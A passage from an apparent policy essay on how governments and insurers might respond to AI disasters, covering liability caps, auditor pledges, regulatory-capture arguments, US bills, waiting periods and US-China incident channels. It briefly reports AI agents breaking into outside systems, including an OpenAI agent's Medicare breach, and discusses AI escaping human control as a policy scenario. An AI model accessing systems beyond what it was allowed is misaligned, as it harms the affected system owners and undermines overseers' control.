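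The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with the same problem in nuclear power by capping the industry's liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the cap does not limit the damage itself. They still think a similar cap, offered in return, could encourage AI companies to adopt rigorous safety standards.

Trout doubts that the right kind of insurance will appear without government help. Companies that underestimate their risks will buy too little, so the government would have to require it. Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. The insurer would have little past data for setting premiums, but Trout argues that this would push it to examine the companies closely, since it could not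 safely wait for claims.

The companies would elect the mutual's board, which would give them some say over one another's behaviour. But established developers could also use their votes to overcharge a newcomer or refuse to insure it, and it could not legally operate without insurance. NEIL's members had less reason to do this because they rarely competed, so an AI mutual would need outside directors or a right of appeal to a regulator.

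### Six companies agree to hire auditors

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House that they would each set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). All six had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September.

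The companies must also announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. One aim is to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agent did at Medicare. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

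How much this achieves will depend on what the auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that audits cover models that companies use only internally, which would include the agent in the Medicare breach.

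A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal, and Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also propose waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditing firms.

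The December agreement also lacks the peer pressure that INPO relied on. Each company hires its own auditor and each board reviews its own company, so an executive could get a bad report without any competitor finding out.

The agreement may have some legal force despite being voluntary. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court held a tugboat's owner liable for not fitting a working radio, although most tugboats didn't have one. The court asked what a reasonable owner would have done, and radios were cheap compared with the cargo. After an AI accident, victims could similarly argue that a company was negligent if it ignored standards it had publicly promised to meet.

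### Who would pay for the rules?

The 1962 drug law hurt small firms' research much more than large firms', because each application to the FDA had a high fixed cost. AI rules could do the same. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, 4% for one that takes in $500 million, and twice the revenue of one that takes in $10 million.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". Sacks means using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open-source models. He repeated the charge after *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for new legislation. Amodei's plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait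 of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. Sacks replied that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He thought the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Amodei had already answered the general charge in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He says Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. He also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. The main duties in New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. The 1962 law had no such exemption for small drug firms, so its history is weaker evidence about rules of this kind than Sacks's argument suggests.

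The waiting period also fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic only wants to protect its position, because a 90-day delay would halve a developer's lead over a rival that is six months behind and doesn't have to wait. But if every frontier developer has to wait, the delay helps preserve their ranking. Judging whether a rule is capture therefore requires knowing exactly whom it covers.

Revenue thresholds also have problems. A growing company faces the full cost of the rules when it reaches $500 million in revenue, just as it may be starting to threaten the leaders. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute the claim that these laws spare them. They could bear some of the cost indirectly, for example if large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier. A threshold can also miss a rich company with no sales. In 2025 investors valued the AI start-up Safe Superintelligence at $32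 billion before it had released a product.

VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks differently, saying that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and alter. This is a good reason not to exempt every small developer, but it undermines Amodei's defence, because rules that cover small developers will impose the costs Sacks describes. One solution is to choose which models to test based on their capabilities, regardless of the developer's revenue, and have the government pay to test small developers' models. Amodei supports part of this, since he favours testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier.

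Some critics think regulatory capture is the wrong concern. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, says big companies don't need to capture these regulations because they originated them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic's interests are a good reason for someone else to write the final rules, though those interests don't make its proposals wrong.

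## State interest: would governments slow AI or take it over?

For decades after Three Mile Island, American utilities ordered no new power reactors, but the US Navy kept buying reactors for its ships. Eighteen Ohio-class submarines, which run on reactors and carry nuclear missiles, entered service between 1981 and 1997. The Soviet Union kept building nuclear submarines after Chernobyl. Germany closed its power reactors after Fukushima but still hosts American nuclear bombs, which its air force trains to drop. If governments treat AI the same way, a disaster could lead them to restrict what companies offer the public without restricting military AI.

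### What governments can do without

Factors other than accidents explain part of this contrast. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors by 1979 because growth in electricity demand had slowed. The Navy didn't depend on customers, and it had no good substitute for nuclear power, since a diesel submarine has to take in air regularly to recharge its batteries.

Accidents did change military programmes. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy introduced much stricter checks on the parts that keep water out, and kept building submarines. The government went further with a plutonium-producing reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, that used graphite like the one at Chernobyl. It shut the reactor for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it. The country already had more plutonium than its weapons needed, so it lost little by closing the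 reactor.

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died within months. Public alarm about fallout grew, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, and the United States carried out most of its tests after signing.

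These cases suggest that governments restrain technologies they can do without. This rule is easy to misuse, because any technology a government gave up will look dispensable afterwards. To make predictions with it, a forecaster has to judge beforehand what the government could use instead and what it would lose to a rival by giving the technology up. A government's need for a technology can also take years to overcome restraints on it. Japan badly needed nuclear power in 2011, but most of its reactors stood idle for years.

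A government can give up nuclear power stations and keep nuclear submarines, because they use different reactors and different organisations run them. Military and civilian AI are harder to separate. The US military's Maven system reportedly ran Claude, which Anthropic also sells to ordinary customers. A ban on training stronger models would therefore hold back the armed forces too, unless the government exempted its own work. The US government did something similar with dangerous germs after 2001, when it restricted private access while expanding its own research.

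### Restraint, acceleration or licensing

Some people, including Krueger, expect governments to restrain AI because leaders will come to fear losing control of it more than they fear a rival. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes what restraint would involve. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would gain time and show China that the Americans were serious, and the two countries could then negotiate a slowdown. The group thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by the United States alone would not be enough.

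If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the last step of the plan by Lifland and his colleagues would be for the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Restraint could be fragile under this plan, because each government would have to judge whether the other was determined to race and would have good reason to suspect that it was.

The best-known forecast of a state takeover is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle such a technology. He expected growing capabilities to lead to this even without a disaster. But a disaster could speed it up by showing officials how powerful AI had become, and a government that expected its rivals to keep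 developing AI would see little reason to stop.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, makes part of this argument. He says American companies need to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, he did not propose that the government should run these private companies.

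Fear of rivals can also lead people to expect the opposite result. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from a defence think tank in Washington, warns that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust, stall American innovation and leave the country behind its competitors. It cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. That figure is a poor measure of the accident's effect, because reactor orders had begun to fall about five years earlier. Fukushima supports the warning better, since China kept building reactors afterwards while Germany closed its own.

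Licensing would both restrain AI developers and support them. Needing the government's permission to release, or even train, a powerful model would slow a developer down. But a licence would also give the approved model official backing, and officials would learn about new capabilities before anyone else. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said AI might need a process like the FDA's, according to Frazier's *The End of the AI Binary* (2026). The next month, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

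The kind of disaster would affect which response governments chose. After an accident, politicians could blame the company that built the system, which would favour restraint or licensing. They might also decide that private companies were too careless to control the technology, and take it over. After an attack, they would want better AI for defence and limits on who could use the strongest models. An accident inside a secret military programme might lead to no public response, because the government would hold the evidence, as it does in the Minab case.

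An AI that escaped human control would be the best argument for restraint, since winning the race to build AI does not help a country that cannot control it. But a small escape might not persuade anyone to hold back. Australia responded to the Medicare breach by planning a regulator and did not try to stop companies from developing stronger agents.

### Washington after Mythos

In early 2026 the Trump administration firmly favoured accelerating AI development. Vice President J.D. Vance had dismissed safety concerns in a speech in Paris, and the Justice Department had a task force to challenge state laws that interfered with AI development. Then, in April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute found that an unsophisticated attacker could use Mythos or a new OpenAI model to carry out extensive cyberattacks. Within weeks, Frazier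 writes, the White House was considering reviewing models before their release.

Officials reacted to a demonstration of what the model could do, although no disaster had occurred. This supports Krueger's view that governments do not have to wait for deaths before acting. Their next actions are harder to fit to a single forecast.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Binding? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
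| By early June | Executive order on testing models' hacking abilities | No | Officials see new capabilities early |
| 12 June | Export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 | Yes | The public loses access |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | No | Companies police themselves |
| November | Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | Yes | Chinese developers have less computing power |
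| Early December | Three proposals in Congress | Not yet law | The government could block dangerous models |

The June order was the closest the government came to taking control of a model. It barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. According to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, this meant in practice withdrawing the model from the public. He calls the result a de facto licensing regime and criticises the government for improvising it from laws not written for frontier AI. Anthropic had no formal chance to contest the decision beforehand.

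The order did not lead to a lasting licensing system. In November, Anthropic made a newer model, Fable 5.2, generally available with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Both of the year's binding measures relied on export law. This fits the idea that the government restrains AI most willingly when it can keep the technology from foreigners, who may be rivals or attackers. But officials may have used export law because it was already available. Frazier argues that the president cannot legally require companies to submit their models for vetting unless Congress authorizes it. He cites the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. If he is right, the lack of binding rules at home reflects the limits of officials' legal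 authority more than their preferences.

By September the administration had returned to a gentler approach, even though AI agents had broken into several outside systems over the summer. The one-page accord of 29 September asks companies to accept outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, which six companies began to arrange in December. It also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but described it as only a start, while David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

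On the same day, Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services and backed the rapid construction of data centres despite objections from local communities, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements, which governments had to manage carefully. He then said the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation", as IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports.

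### The bills in Congress

Congress could give the government the legal powers it lacked in June. *The strongest AI bills yet* (*Transformer* newsletter, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it comes closest to the FDA's system. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

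The FRONTIER Act began as a compromise between a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. The version they introduced in July would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model for 45 days, and then for another 90, after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as a single incident that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or did $1 billion of damage to property. The Medicare breach did far less harm than that, so the power would have mattered mostly when officials expected something much worse.

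Writing about an earlier draft of the bill, Bullock argued that the government should build up its expertise before it needs it, because nobody can assemble a competent regulator in days or even months. He opposed the draft because it would have overridden too many state laws. But he thought such a law could be useful even if the Commerce Department showed little enthusiasm at first, since a later emergency might create the political will to use it. Congress passed Kefauver's bill in 1962, when an emergency had created similar political will.

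None of the three proposals would put the government in charge of building frontier AI. Together with the June order, they make licensing look more likely than a takeover in the United States. But this evidence comes from a year without a major disaster, and after September 11 Congress approved powers that it had previously refused.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Amodei wants the government to slow AI without stopping it. In his November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His main proposal for slowing AI is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model in its own research. He likens this to a control rod, the part of a reactor that slows the nuclear reaction. Anthropic has already committed to a 14-day wait.

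The wait might delay superintelligence by less than he hopes. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using their best existing AI, which is only slightly behind the new one.

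In September Amodei had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Between the two results, each extra day of waiting adds about $(126-37)/(60-14) \approx 1.9$ days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, 90 days would buy about six months, and a full year would require a wait of

$$60 + \frac{365-126}{1.9} \approx 186 \text{ days}.$$

That is about twice the longest wait Amodei has proposed. The model's answer depends on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody knows precisely, and the model comes from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. But the effect is small because a rule that delays the use of new AI models leaves researchers free to keep working with the old ones, and that is true whatever the exact numbers are.

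Even a four-month delay could use up much of the American lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by denying them chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and the machines that make them. A longer lead would make a slowdown at home easier for the state to accept, because slowing down would not mean letting China catch up.

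Such pressure has not so far prevented modest agreements with China, though it could make China less willing to cooperate. In November the United States limited Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, yet later that week Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached an understanding on military AI. Chinese companies can also still buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence, though Bessent said they had ordered few, according to AsiaOne.

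### Artificial intelligence next to earthquakes

The Chinese government has planned for AI emergencies more openly than the American government has. In February 2025 it published a National Emergency Response Plan that lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as dangers that call for monitoring and prevention. Two months later, Xi asked the Communist Party's leaders to set up systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

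A Chinese national standards committee has since issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, the same four phases China uses for natural disasters. Chinese officials would therefore not have to invent a procedure after an AI disaster, as Australian officials partly had to.

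China also has a form of licensing. Since 2023, companies offering AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers "core socialist values" as well as discrimination and reliability. Zhang and colleagues find that the current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and do much less to prevent catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require frontier developers to test for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance how to respond if a model has them.

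None of this means China wants to slow AI down. At the November summit Xi called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other countries to use AI to upgrade their industries. Listing AI beside earthquakes commits the government to managing a disaster, but not necessarily to telling anyone else about it. The Soviet Union had emergency services in 1986 but at first kept quiet about Chernobyl.

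China both promotes and controls AI, much as Washington is beginning to do. The Chinese government can impose licensing more easily because it does not need approval from an independent legislature or court. After a serious accident, it could quickly halt a company's work or move that work into a state laboratory, and outsiders might struggle to tell which it had done.

### A hotline without an agency

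In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

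The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. It helped them communicate in later crises, but it did not require either side to give up a weapon. The AI channel is similar in this respect, so it is weak evidence that either government would accept limits on AI itself.

In November Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations. If it covers only major operations, a commander could approve one and then let AI choose thousands of targets within it. Even the stricter version might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, where, according to Amodei, a human made the final decision.

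After Chernobyl, governments could agree on two conventions in five months because the IAEA already had a permanent staff, both superpowers as members and guidelines to work from. No organisation for AI has all of these. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it reviews evidence and cannot inspect a company or coordinate an emergency response. If a disaster happened next year, diplomats would have to negotiate the rules while also deciding who should administer them.

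People have suggested the IAEA as a model for AI since at least 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it to the US Senate. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the agency, warns in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that it offers lessons but not a blueprint. The agency was founded more than a decade after the Second World War ended. She argues that the popular story that Hiroshima shocked world leaders into controlling nuclear technology is too simple, because several of them believed they could not stop the weapons from spreading anyway.

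The IAEA also served American interests. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology while limiting the spread of weapons. Röhrlich points out that the proposal also helped make nuclear development look legitimate and drew attention away from its military uses. An international AI agency could do the same for today's developers. It might make the technology safer while speeding up its spread, much as a domestic licence could.

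Röhrlich finds that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology was never obvious, although defenders of the nuclear model sometimes say it was easy to draw, and critics reply that AI has no such line. Governments argued over the nuclear line for decades and chose the controls they could agree on over the most reliable ones. Negotiators therefore would not need a perfect definition of dangerous AI before they started, but they should expect a compromise that leaves gaps.

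Relations between the great powers are less favourable than they were in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce tension with the West and spend less on weapons, and he had met Ronald Reagan the previous November. Civilian nuclear power was also fairly mature by then, so the Soviet Union did not risk losing a race by reporting its accidents. American and Chinese leaders both expect AI to bring growth and military strength, and its capabilities change so quickly that a few months' lead seems valuable. A 2026 Euronews headline reads "Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation".

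Governments would also find it harder to report AI incidents to each other. The Soviet state ran the reactor at Chernobyl and could have told its neighbours at once. The US government can warn China about an AI incident only if a private company finds it and reports it, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

The most likely treaty would therefore ask the United States and China to give up only what they can do without. They would lose little by promising to report a runaway AI agent or to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons under human control, which both had already endorsed in 2024. Limiting the training of stronger models would require them to give up much more, and each would need strong evidence that the other was complying. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme to make them, which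 was easier because the treaty had no inspectors.
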